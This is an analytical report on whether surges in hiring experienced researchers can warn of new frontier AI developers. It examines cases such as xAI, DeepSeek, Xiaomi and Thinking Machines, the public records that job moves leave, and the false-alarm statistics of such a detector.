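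The credits on Xiaomi's papers help narrow this down. *MiMo* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 core contributors and 42 others for the first model, but not Luo. The list is openly incomplete, so her absence is suggestive but not conclusive. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) lists 57 core contributors and marks Luo as a corresponding author.

Of the 57 core contributors in 2026, 29 had already appeared on the 2025 paper, 16 of them in the core group. The other 28 names are new, so about half of the core team had joined the work, or at least the credits, in about eight months. The papers do not give anyone's previous employer, so this could equally be a hiring surge or Xiaomi moving its own engineers onto the project.

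DeepSeek's records show few people who might have gone to Xiaomi. Its V4 report credits nearly 300 people and marks ten as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). At least five key researchers have left since the second half of 2025, and KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* gives their destinations as Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and DeepRoute.ai. If only five went to these four employers, Xiaomi hired one or two of them.

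Xiaomi became competitive on 22 September 2026, when it released MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The model scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 26 for the previous MiMo and ahead of GLM-5.3 (45) and Kimi K3 (44), the leading open-weight models from two other Chinese developers. *消息称小米大模型负责人罗福莉晋升至 22 级*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, credits the gain to more computing power for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and improves from graded results. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's large-model work, may well have decided how to use that computing power. The order of events suggests only that Xiaomi could build a first model without a visible hiring surge, and that it got close to the leaders after hiring at least one person who had done so before.

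DeepSeek is the main counterexample to the idea that fast entry needs experienced hires from incumbents. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, set it up in 2023, and about 18 months later it released DeepSeek-R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1. Liang has said that he hired mainly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. In *Mu-ming Poo*, an interview translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the Chinese scientist describes a culture of small teams of ambitious young researchers who work largely without supervision. Someone watching departures from OpenAI and Google would have had no reason to look at DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek did have some experienced people and resources to draw on. Luo had led a project on a multilingual language model at Alibaba's research academy before she joined High-Flyer in 2022, and the fund already owned thousands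 of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a newcomer must recruit from the leading laboratories, but weaker evidence against the claim that it needs some experienced people. High-Flyer had recruited those people quietly, and few outsiders thought of it as an AI laboratory.

### Surges without a frontier model

Inflection came closest to the frontier before it lost most of its staff. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, both from DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Reid Hoffman. The next year it raised $1.3 billion and announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s. On 7 March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it said reached more than 94 per cent of GPT-4's average performance across its tests with 40 per cent of the training compute. Twelve days later Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff. Inflection continued under a new chief executive,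 sold AI services to businesses and stopped trying to build frontier models.

Thinking Machines Lab is still in that race. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 with Barret Zoph and others. Its first product, according to Contrary Research, was Tinker, a service that lets developers adapt existing models. Zoph went back to OpenAI in January 2026 and on to Google DeepMind in August. His colleague Luke Metz also returned to OpenAI and later joined Meta. A hiring surge can partly reverse, and an outsider who counts only arrivals would miss the departures.

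Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) gives its size as 975 billion weights, of which about 41 billion are active for an average prompt. Inkling may have been the best open model at first, but Xiaomi's took first place in September. The company has since released Inkling 2 Small, and FutureSearch counts it among the American companies pushing open models forward. Thinking Machines was 21 months old in November 2026, younger than xAI was when Grok-3 came out.

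Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they promised to make a single product, a safe superintelligence. The company has about 50 employees. As of 14 November 2026, it had released no model, product or paper (FutureSearch, 2026), so outsiders cannot judge how good its work is. In August one of its investors said that a launch was days away, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* repeated claims that a secret model was already in testing, but no launch followed.

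In July 2026, Nvidia invested in the company and promised it access to Nvidia's newest chips. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, the companies expect a tenfold increase in the lab's computing capacity. They did not disclose the size of the investment, which other reports put at $5 billion. Hiring had drawn attention to the company two years earlier. If hiring matters mostly in combination with chips, an analyst should have been more worried in July 2026 than at any time before.

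FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives a 42 per cent chance that the company will have shown nothing by the end of 2028. It also forecasts a frontier-class model around April 2031, known to outsiders only through leaks and expert assessment. The company publishes almost nothing, so these forecasts deserve little weight individually. Still, Safe Superintelligence is the nearest commercial equivalent to a covert project. Outsiders know who works there but have not been able to tell from that what they have built.

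Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind to found Reflection AI in March 2024, at first to build software that writes code. By October 2025 it had about 60 staff, mostly from DeepMind and OpenAI, and Exame's *Reflection AI levanta US$ 2 bilhões para desafiar a China* (2025) reported a plan to release a large model early in 2026. The company released the model, called Beam, on 5 October 2026, with middling results.

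Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) compares Beam with other open-weight models. On Terminal Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, Beam scored 80.1, GLM 5.2 scored 81.0 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6. On a software engineering test, Beam beat GLM 5.2 by less than half a point and trailed DeepSeek by nearly 30. Reflection says Beam needs a quarter to a third as much computing power to run as GLM 5.2, but its formula leaves out several things that use computing power. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 8 per cent chance of having the top open model before 2028.

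Lack of experienced people does not explain this gap, since Reflection had more of them in 2025 than xAI visibly had in 2023. Computing power may explain some of it. Turing Post dates Reflection's two large compute deals to June and July 2026, a few months before the launch. The larger, with SpaceX, is worth up to $6.3 billion. Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 26,000 H100-equivalents, counting each as 2.5 H100s. The company says Beam's scores were still rising when this training stopped.

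Other surges are too recent to judge. *Tencent Poaches ByteDance Researchers as China AI Race Heats Up* (Osawa, Liu and Yang) describes Tencent recruiting from ByteDance in late 2025, after Tencent had seemed for years to stay out of China's competition over AI models.

### Teams that move together

A company can also acquire a whole team in one transaction, most simply by buying its employer, as SpaceX did with Cursor in August 2026. The staff may keep the same job titles and desks, and their profiles may still list the same employer.

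A company can use a licence deal to hire another company's staff without buying the company. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders and most of its roughly 70 employees, and paid to license Inflection's models. Press reports put the total at about $650 million. Inflection kept its name and technology, but Britain's competition regulator still reviewed the arrangement as a merger, and cleared it that September.

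Meta's investment in Scale AI falls between these two. Meta did not take over the company, but it hired the chief executive and part of his team. It also agreed to buy NFDG, the venture capital firm of Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman, before hiring both men. According to FutureSearch, Meta had earlier tried to buy Safe Superintelligence but was refused. Gross, then Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, left for Meta the same month.

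These deals can be easier to spot than ordinary hiring, because the sums are so large that the press usually reports them and some need approval from regulators. But software built to follow individual careers could miss them by treating 70 departures in a week as a data error, so it would need to track deals as well as people.

### What the ten cases support

Eight of the ten organisations had something that could reasonably be called a hiring surge, though including Mistral is generous, since only three early names are certain. The evidence for the other two, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, is too thin. Four of the eight (xAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta) went on to release a competitive model. Inflection may also have done so, by its own figures, and then lost its team. Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection had not released one by November 2026.

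Four of the eight succeeded, but that count depends heavily on how success is defined. Mistral counts partly because it ranked itself second in 2024. If having one of the better open-weight models were enough, Thinking Machines and Reflection might also qualify, and with Inflection the count would be seven. Only Safe Superintelligence would not count under any definition.

Leaving Inflection aside, six organisations in the table entered successfully. Four had a visible hiring surge first, DeepSeek had none, and the evidence for Xiaomi is unclear. Someone relying on hiring surges alone would have missed at least DeepSeek, the entrant that surprised people most.

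These fractions would be imprecise even if the cases were a random sample. For four successes in eight, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 16 to 84 per cent.

The companies in the table are not a random sample. Most are well known because they succeeded, because a famous person founded them or because they raised billions of dollars. A start-up that hired five people from DeepMind and closed a year later would probably not appear in any list, and there could be dozens. Leaving out such failures makes surges look more successful than they are. The table also leaves out the developers of Kimi and GLM, because nobody has published a comparable account of whom they hired and when. Both have models that outscore Beam on at least one test. If they grew as DeepSeek did, entry without a surge is more common than the table suggests.

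The eight cases are also not independent, because one company's hiring surge often draws people from another. OpenAI and DeepMind supplied founders or early recruits to nearly all the Western companies. Gross appears in two rows, and by 2026 Thinking Machines was losing people to the laboratories they had come from. The three companies without a frontier model are still operating, so any of them could produce one next year.

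A better estimate would need a definition of a surge fixed in advance, a list of every organisation that met it, including obscure ones, and a set date for checking the results. Keenable's list is the closest thing available, but it covers only moves between seven laboratories, so it would miss any newcomer. Without a complete list, nobody can say how many such alarms would be false.

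## What records a hiring surge leaves

Nobody keeps a register of the people who can build frontier models, or of who employs them. Anyone who wants a complete list of hiring surges has to build it from records that employees, employers, courts and journalists made for other reasons. The table lists the main records and their typical delays in the United States.

| Record | Who makes it | When outsiders can see it | How someone avoids leaving it |
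|---|---|---|---|
| Professional profile | Employee | Weeks or months after the move | Doesn't update the profile |
| Author or contributor list | Laboratory | When the paper or model comes out | Publishes nothing, or no names |
| Job advertisement | Employer | At once, before any hire | Approaches candidates privately |
| Visa labour-condition application | Employer | Six weeks to four and a half months after the official decision | Hires people who don't need the visa |
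| Company registration | Founders | Days or weeks | Uses an existing company |
| Fundraising filing | Company | Weeks after the first investment | Takes money from an owner or a state |
| Trade-secret lawsuit | Former employer | Months after the departure | Gives nobody grounds to sue |
| Press report | Journalists | Days, or even before the move | Keeps recruits and their colleagues quiet |

### Professional profiles

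Most attempts to count AI staff use LinkedIn, where people enter their own jobs. Data companies copy the profiles at intervals and sell the results. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes one such dataset, with about 104 million profiles covering roughly 65 per cent of the US workforce. The dataset over-represents office workers, large firms and cities, so AI researchers in San Francisco are probably among the people it covers best.

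New jobs reach the dataset late because people put off updating their profiles and the data companies revisit each profile only occasionally. In *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026) found a median gap of 58 days between successive copies of a profile in Revelio's data. A researcher who updated her profile on her first day would therefore typically show up about a month later. Revelio tries to estimate the moves that people have not yet reported by checking how far its earlier counts of a company's staff fell short of later ones, but that can't work well for a company founded last month. Revelio also leaves out military personnel, freelancers and any employer with fewer than five visible profiles.

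People also edit the past jobs on their profiles. Bloom and colleagues followed about 29 million established US users from August 2020 to January 2026, and 19.7 per cent of them changed the title or description of a job they had already left. In technology the share was nearly a third. Many added AI to old jobs. Using 2026 profiles to measure AI work before ChatGPT would overstate it by around 30 per cent, so any study of past hiring surges needs copies of the profiles made at the time.

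The same habit provides a weak early signal. Such editing becomes more common in the six months before a change of employer, rising from 1.1 per cent a year ahead to a peak of 2.4 per cent. Several edits in one team at OpenAI might precede a joint departure, but even at the peak most people about to move are not editing anything.

An analyst also has to decide from a profile whether its owner can build models. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tried this on a large scale, looking for people at consulting firms who could do technical work on AI safety. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services and had about 3.27 million employees in total. They then used keyword filters and language models to assess the staff's LinkedIn profiles. To measure the errors, two people independently rated 585 profiles by hand.

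The best version of the method recognised 79 per cent of the people the human raters considered qualified and wrongly accepted 7.4 per cent of the rest, so a positive result was about eleven times as common among qualified people as among others. Applied to 3.27 million people, however, a 7.4 per cent error rate would produce about 240,000 false positives. Schons and colleagues combined the results with assumptions about how rare such talent is and estimated that 1,121 people were qualified, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165.

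No talent was detected in 126 of the 403 firms, or 31 per cent. Some of these firms may advertise skills they don't have. Others may employ capable people who aren't on LinkedIn, or whose work falls outside the definition of talent, which may leave out specialists in running models in production.

As a check, the group also applied its method to well-known AI companies. It estimated that Anthropic, which then had about 2,000 employees, had nine machine-learning researchers. Language models had not read the individual profiles for Anthropic, so the estimate relied on keywords and on assumptions suited to consultancies, where such researchers are rare. The method undercounted Anthropic's researchers even though the company was not hiding them, which suggests it could also miss an unusual concentration of talent inside an organisation that looks ordinary.

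The screening rules would also have excluded most fast entrants. Schons and colleagues dropped 636 organisations for having about ten employees or fewer and 11 for being less than two years old. xAI would have been too young to pass until a month after it released Grok-3. These rules suited a search for established contractors, but a monitor for fast entrants would need nearly the opposite rules.

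### Papers, model reports and code

Scientific papers list their authors' employers, so a new affiliation on a paper is good evidence that someone has moved. But papers take months to publish, and many people in industry publish little. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 US-based AI researchers through their papers and payroll records. Three years after moving, academics who had left permanently for industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year than academics who had moved between universities, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish at all. Researchers who move from one company to another may have stopped publishing long before the move.

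The credits in a laboratory's technical reports can be more informative. Xiaomi's show how much its core team changed within eight months, and DeepSeek's mark contributors who have left. But developers usually publish them with the model, so the credits for a newcomer's first competitive model give no warning of it.

Public code repositories record who contributed what and exactly when. Matching contributors' accounts to real people is laborious, and Schons and colleagues could not do it systematically for their sample. These records may still be useful for following a short list of known engineers, if their new employer lets them contribute to public repositories.

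### Job advertisements

A job advertisement can appear before a laboratory has hired anyone, and it often describes the work. Thinking Machines Lab advertised on the jobs board of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, for a researcher in "RL Scaling", meaning large-scale reinforcement learning, at $350,000 to $475,000 a year. The listing gave the company's size as 11 to 50 employees. An outsider could infer from the listing that the company intended to train its own models as well as adapt other people's.

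The most thorough count of such advertisements is *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. It was designed to separate people who build AI systems from those who only use AI at work. Experts labelled 1,023 US advertisements by hand and judged 230 to be for AI development jobs. The team then wrote more than 60 labelling rules, some based on phrases such as "build machine learning pipelines" and others on a language model's answer to a question. They used these rules to label 50,000 more advertisements, then trained a simple statistical classifier on them.

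The brief tested the classifier on 108 hand-labelled advertisements. Its text counts 45 of these as AI development jobs and a table counts 63, but only 45 fits the reported error rates. The classifier found 43 of those 45 and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63.

The classifier flagged about 1.6 million of 484.6 million US advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026 as AI development jobs, including 331,445 in 2025. The small test is a poor guide to how many of these are genuine. If the classifier had wrongly flagged ordinary advertisements as often as it did in the test, it would have flagged more than 50 million, so the test cases must have been much harder than usual. But even an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about 485,000 false matches, or 30 per cent of those it flagged.

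The brief also estimates that 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita assumed that AI's share of job advertisements in each occupation equals its share of jobs, an assumption nobody has tested directly for AI roles. CSET's older method counted every job in certain occupations and would have given nearly 28 million.

Even the lower figure is about a hundred times the roughly 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues attribute to the leading AI companies. The data could show that a bank or a carmaker was expanding its AI work, but a frontier project would be a tiny part of the total. Advertisements are also a poor guide to senior recruitment. Musk and Zuckerberg approached recruits directly, and the leaders of a project who wanted to avoid attention would do the same.

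### Visa applications

An employer that wants to hire a foreign researcher on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, must file a labour condition application with the Department of Labor before petitioning for the visa. According to h1bagent, an anonymous website that tabulates the data, the public files give the employer's name, the job title, the exact wage and the place of work. AI Analytics' *DOL OFLC visa labor disclosures (H-2A, H-2B, PERM, LCA)* also lists the occupation code, the law firm and the decision. Neither description mentions the worker's name. An application doesn't guarantee a hire, since some employers never file the petition and the government rejects some petitions.

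The department releases the files every quarter. *OFLC Releases Public Disclosure Data and Selected Program Statistics for Q3* (2026), a notice posted by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), announces the release on 14 August 2026 of decisions made up to 30 June. AILA's *OFLC Releases Public Disclosure Data and Selected Program Statistics for Q1* (2026) gives a release date of 13 February for the quarter that ended in December. An application decided on the last day of a quarter therefore became public after about six weeks, and one decided on the first day after about four and a half months.

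*This New AI Startup Led By a Former OpenAI Exec* (Shibu, 2025) cites a Business Insider report that Thinking Machines' filings listed three technical staff on $450,000 and a fourth on $500,000. The company had no product at the time. American Bazaar dates the figures to the first quarter of 2025, so they reached the press at least three months later, at the start of July.

The filings covered only a small part of the hiring. By February 2025, according to Contrary Research, Thinking Machines had recruited roughly 30 researchers from top laboratories, 20 of them from OpenAI. Four applications would account for about one in eight of them. Citizens and permanent residents don't need a visa, and the department's files don't include the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. Akcigit and colleagues found that 45 per cent of AI researchers in US industry between 2011 and 2021 were born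 there, so at most a little over half could ever have needed a visa.

Ellis' *Thinking Machines Lab Inc*, a page from a company that tabulates the official data, shows 11 applications from the laboratory in 2025 and one in 2024. The 2024 application came before Mira Murati announced the company in February 2025, but if the department decided it near the end of the year, it would normally have become public around the time of the announcement, too late to give any extra warning.

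An analyst who already knows a company's name can look it up in minutes, but finding an unknown company is harder. The U.S. Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026) reports 426,659 applications in the nine months to June 2026. Few employers offer machine-learning scientists $450,000, so an analyst could search the applications for unfamiliar employers that do. A cautious employer could evade this search by filing under a dull company name, or by offering a modest salary and paying the rest as a bonus or shares, which the filings for Thinking Machines did not include.

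### Registrations and fundraising

Company registers record a company's creation date and usually its directors, but not its employees. Without Musk's name on it, the X.AI filing would not have stood out among the many others.

A US company that raises money by selling shares privately usually files a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale. The notice lists the company's directors and senior executives and the amount raised so far. Some companies use a legal exemption that requires no notice. The filing is more useful alongside a few known hires, because a large sum suggests that a team of researchers might also be able to buy chips.

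Listed companies state their total headcount in annual reports, and Revelio Labs uses those figures to correct its own counts. No such benchmark exists for most private start-ups, and a headcount for all of Google wouldn't reveal a new team within it.

### Lawsuits over departing staff

Lawsuits are rare, but they contain details that other public records, such as profiles and visa forms, lack. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reports that xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" to get at xAI's secrets. The eight had left xAI over the summer, so the suit made the pattern public within weeks or a few months. The complaint discussed pay offers, source code and messages with an OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

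A complaint gives one side's account. OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) disputes much of it, including an interview presentation that OpenAI says never took place. It also points out that one of the two engineers at the centre of the case never joined the company. He seems to be among the eight, so a list that counted all eight as moves to OpenAI would be at least one too high. OpenAI also objected that the complaint named several people who had done nothing except change jobs, but those are the names that would help a monitor track hiring.

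Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight departures at around the same time but to no misconduct by OpenAI. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports her view that possessing trade secrets does not by itself count as misusing them. xAI tried again and lost in June because, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

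The rulings may discourage similar suits, since employers now know that a cluster of departures can't sustain a case by itself. This suit also involved an established laboratory hiring from a younger one. To expose a new entrant, an incumbent would have to sue over employees who had left to join it, and the incumbent would need to know where they had gone.

### Press reports and automated lists

Journalists are often the fastest source. On 16 January 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described departures from Thinking Machines within the previous week, several of them back to OpenAI. Profile data would probably have taken a month or more to show these departures. But reporters write about well-known people at well-known companies, and they need someone willing to talk.

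Software that compiles lists of moves from press coverage can give unstable results. Keenable, which compiled the list of 50 moves discussed earlier, produced another in the same week for a different request. The 50-move list covers events up to 27 August 2026. The other, *Thinking Machines supplied the largest researcher corridor* (2026), used a search made on 26 August and contains only 25 moves.

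| | 50-move list | 25-move list |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories included | Seven named laboratories | Leading laboratories and new ones started or joined by prominent researchers |
| Most frequent destination | Meta, 26 moves | OpenAI, 10 moves |
| Largest single flow | OpenAI to Meta, 14 | Thinking Machines to OpenAI, 6 |
| Moves from OpenAI to Meta | 14 | 2 |
| Month recorded | Usually the announcement | Usually the announcement |

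Differing definitions can't explain the gap, because the 25-move list defined a frontier laboratory more broadly and should have included more moves. Both lists covered OpenAI and Meta. By late July 2025 the press had already named or counted ten recruits from OpenAI to Meta, so the 25-move list omitted at least eight. The conclusion drawn from it was that the two companies "exchanged people rather than moving in one direction". An analyst who had only that list would have overlooked the most conspicuous hiring surge of the period.

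One advantage of the broader definition is that the 25-move list includes the kind of move that matters most for detecting a fast entrant. It reports that David Silver, Yann LeCun and Jeff Dean left established laboratories to start or join new ones. The 50-move list leaves them out because it covers only seven laboratories. Keenable warns that the software may make errors and that nobody at the company verifies the results. Two lists from one service aren't enough to judge how reliable such software is in general, but they show that a count of moves means little without the names and the definition used to compile it.

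### What a government can see

Employers report wages to the authorities whether or not their staff use LinkedIn. Akcigit and colleagues used a Census Bureau database built from state unemployment-insurance records, which covers more than 95 per cent of private-sector jobs in the United States. It lists the employer and the worker's earnings for each job, each quarter.

The hard part was finding the AI researchers in the data. The group matched authors from a database of scientific papers to workers by name, employer and location, and succeeded for 63 per cent of the paper-author pairs. It counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI and neighbouring subjects than in any other field. The results cover 2001 to 2021. The share of all AI researchers who worked in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Through the 2010s and into the early 2020s, the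 share of academic AI researchers moving to industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent.

With current data, a government could use the same method to look for new employers. Eleven published AI researchers starting work at one young company would show up within a quarter or two, even if none of them had told anyone. Someone like Ross Nordeen, who managed technical programmes at xAI, might not show up, because the method depends on a record of publishing. The method would also miss consultants, because companies report their fees on a tax form that goes to the federal tax authority and not to the unemployment-insurance offices. The tax authority could fill that gap.

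Governments also hold records that are not in the public files. Immigration services have the names on visa petitions, including O-1 petitions, and border agencies know who entered the country and when. Combined with payroll data, these records could show several foreign specialists arriving in one city and being paid by the same obscure company.

Using these records to detect a hiring surge would be much harder legally than technically. Akcigit and colleagues worked with anonymous identifiers, and Census Bureau rules prevented them from publishing figures about very small groups. A team of eleven is the kind of group these rules protect, and there are wider objections to tracking people's careers. The study appeared more than four years after its data ended. A monitor would need legal authority to look at named individuals, and access to the records within months.

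### Coverage outside the United States

Nearly all these sources work best for American companies. The CSET count, the Census study and the data used by Bloom and colleagues cover only the United States. Schons and colleagues searched worldwide, but only in English, and warn that they probably undercounted firms outside the West. Consistent with that warning, they detected no talent at 34 of 130 firms in North America (26 per cent) but at 17 of 40 in Eastern Asia (about 43 per cent). The Asian firms may have had fewer qualified people, or their staff may have been harder to detect. LinkedIn closed its last service for mainland China in 2023, so poor coverage is at least a plausible explanation there.

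Xiaomi and DeepSeek name their contributors in author lists, whereas xAI does not publish a usable list, so an outsider can sometimes learn more about the composition of a Chinese team than an American one. The Chinese business press reported Xiaomi's offer to Luo Fuli months before she confirmed the job. Neither source would help detect a team that had stopped publishing and did not interest reporters.

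American government records cover Chinese researchers only while they are in the United States, where people born in China made up 19 per cent of AI researchers in industry between 2011 and 2021. If one of them goes home to join a laboratory in Beijing, US payroll data show only that her earnings stopped, just as if she had retired. Her new wages appear in Chinese records, which foreign governments normally cannot access. A government running a covert project can therefore usually see who works on it better than any other government can.

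## Turning traces into an alarm

Each of these records shows a few people changing jobs, which happens every week. To get a warning from them, an analyst needs a fixed rule for when the arrivals at one organisation are unusual enough to investigate. Computer security has relied on such rules for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes two ways to find intruders. Software can search for behaviour defined in advance as forbidden, or it can flag whatever is unusual for a given user. A hiring detector has to flag the unusual, because a secret project and an ordinary start-up recruit the same kinds of people and no single job change looks suspicious. It therefore depends on a good estimate of normal hiring.

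### From a list of people to an investigation

The detector would work in six steps:

1. List the people with the experience to build frontier models.
2. Record each change of employer, with its date.
3. Count the arrivals at each organisation within a window of a few months.
4. Compare the count with the normal rate.
5. Raise an alarm if the count reaches a threshold.
6. Investigate the organisation.

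The list can easily become far too long. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) searched job titles and descriptions from US careers between 2010 and 2023 for AI keywords, and classified about 1.2 million people as AI talent. Scher puts the number who matter to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands. Schons and colleagues used a more selective method on consultancy staff, but by their own estimate of how rare qualified people are, fewer than four in every 1,000 profiles it accepted would belong to a qualified person.

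Errors in the list carry over into the counts. The method wrongly accepted 7.4 per cent of unqualified people, so a company that took on 150 ordinary technical employees in four months would appear, on average, to have hired eleven experienced model-builders. It recognised only 79 per cent of qualified people. If an organisation hired eleven of them, the count would reach eleven about one time in thirteen, and it would have to hire sixteen for a 90 per cent chance of the count reaching eleven. These figures assume that each error is independent of the others, and Schons and colleagues designed the method for a different purpose. Still, people would probably have to check the list by hand, which is practical for a few thousand names but not for a million.

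Data companies revisit each profile only every couple of months, so people who joined in different weeks can all show up in the data on the same day. Steady hiring would then look like a surge.

A longer window catches slower recruitment but delays the warning, and a shorter one may include too few arrivals to stand out. Fixed windows can also split a surge in two. xAI assembled its eleven founding researchers and engineers over about half a year, so it's possible that no four-month window contained them all.

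### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A monitor checks 1,000 organisations every four months, which makes 3,000 checks a year. Each organisation normally gains two people from the list between checks. The monitor raises an alarm when an organisation gains eleven or more.

How often ordinary hiring reaches eleven depends on whether people change jobs independently of one another. If they do, the arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events. With an average of two, the chance of eleven or more is

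P(11 or more) = 1 − e⁻² × (2⁰/0! + 2¹/1! + … + 2¹⁰/10!) ≈ 0.0000083

Over 3,000 checks a year, that comes to 0.025 false alarms, or one every 40 years.

Now suppose that hiring comes in clumps, because one recruit brings former colleagues or a company hires a whole team. A geometric distribution is a simple way to describe this. It can have the same average of two, but it produces more empty windows and many more crowded ones. Each extra arrival is two-thirds as likely as the one before, which gives

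P(11 or more) = (2/3)¹¹ ≈ 0.0116

The monitor would then raise about 35 false alarms a year, some 1,400 times as many.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on the number of real attempts. If one organisation a year starts to build a frontier model, and the detector catches 90 per cent of these attempts, that share is 0.9 / (0.9 + false alarms per year).

| | Independent arrivals (Poisson) | Clumped arrivals (geometric) |
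|---|---|---|
| Normal arrivals per window | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that ordinary hiring reaches 11 | 0.0000083 | 0.0116 |
| False alarms a year | 0.025 | 35 |
| Real attempts caught a year | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 97% | 2.5% |

An analyst who had measured only the average hiring rate could not tell which column applied, or therefore whether an alarm was nearly conclusive or would be wrong 39 times out of 40.

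A low share of correct alarms is normal when the thing to be detected is rare. The National Research Council's review of lie detectors, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), finds that the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person caught depends far more on how rare guilt is than on the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing it. In the report's example, described by CBS News, an agency screens 10,000 workers, ten of whom are spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,606 innocent people, or about 200 for each spy caught. The clumped hiring detector does better, with about 39 false alarms for each real attempt it catches, but real attempts are also rare, at one in every 3,000 checks.

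Thirty-five false alarms a year, or about three a month, might be tolerable. A small team could check the names, the job advertisements and the company's own announcements and dismiss most of the alarms within days. But Axelsson thought that an operator who found most alarms to be false would soon learn to ignore all of them, even when there were few enough to investigate. Similarly, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the system useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies for responding to them.

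Applying that idea to hiring could mean waiting for a second alarm at the same organisation in the next window. If windows were independent, clumped but ordinary hiring would produce two alarms in a row only about 0.4 times a year. They probably aren't independent, since a company that is growing quickly in spring is often still growing in summer. Waiting would also shorten the warning by four months.

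### How clumped is AI hiring?

The best large-scale evidence suggests that the independent case is unrealistic. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to reconstruct moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. Among companies that received any AI workers in 2022, the top tenth received 73 per cent of them, up from 56 per cent in 2010. In the geometric example the top tenth would receive about 30 per cent, so even the table's pessimistic column may understate how unevenly people move.

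Li and colleagues also estimated that, in the United States, a company with twice as many past AI arrivals as another could expect slightly more than twice as many new ones. In Southeast Asia it could expect about 2.4 times as many. For other workers the multiple was a little under two in all three regions. They note that this could mean earlier recruits attract later ones, or simply that some companies are always better places to work or have more money to hire.

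These two explanations call for different remedies. If each organisation's arrivals are independent and normal rates follow an exponential distribution across organisations, the pooled counts are exactly geometric, even though people are not following one another. The monitor can then remove most of the false alarms by using a separate normal rate for each organisation. A laboratory that gains ten people per window on average would gain at least eleven in about 42 per cent of windows, so it needs a higher threshold than a small start-up.

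If recruits bring their colleagues, separate rates don't solve the problem, because arrivals at any one organisation still come in clumps. This has happened many times in the industry recently. Meta signed four OpenAI researchers at once in June 2025, for example, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff together. Both explanations therefore probably apply to ordinary hiring at AI companies.

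Separate rates depend on each organisation's history. New organisations have none, and they are the most important ones for a monitor of fast entrants to catch. Histories also go out of date quickly. Li and colleagues identified the most central tenth of companies in each year's network of moves. In the United States, about 27 per cent of the companies central to AI workers' moves dropped out of that group each year, compared with less than 10 per cent for other workers. Their data cover AI workers in general, most of whom will never train a frontier model, so the numbers may differ for the few thousand people who matter here.

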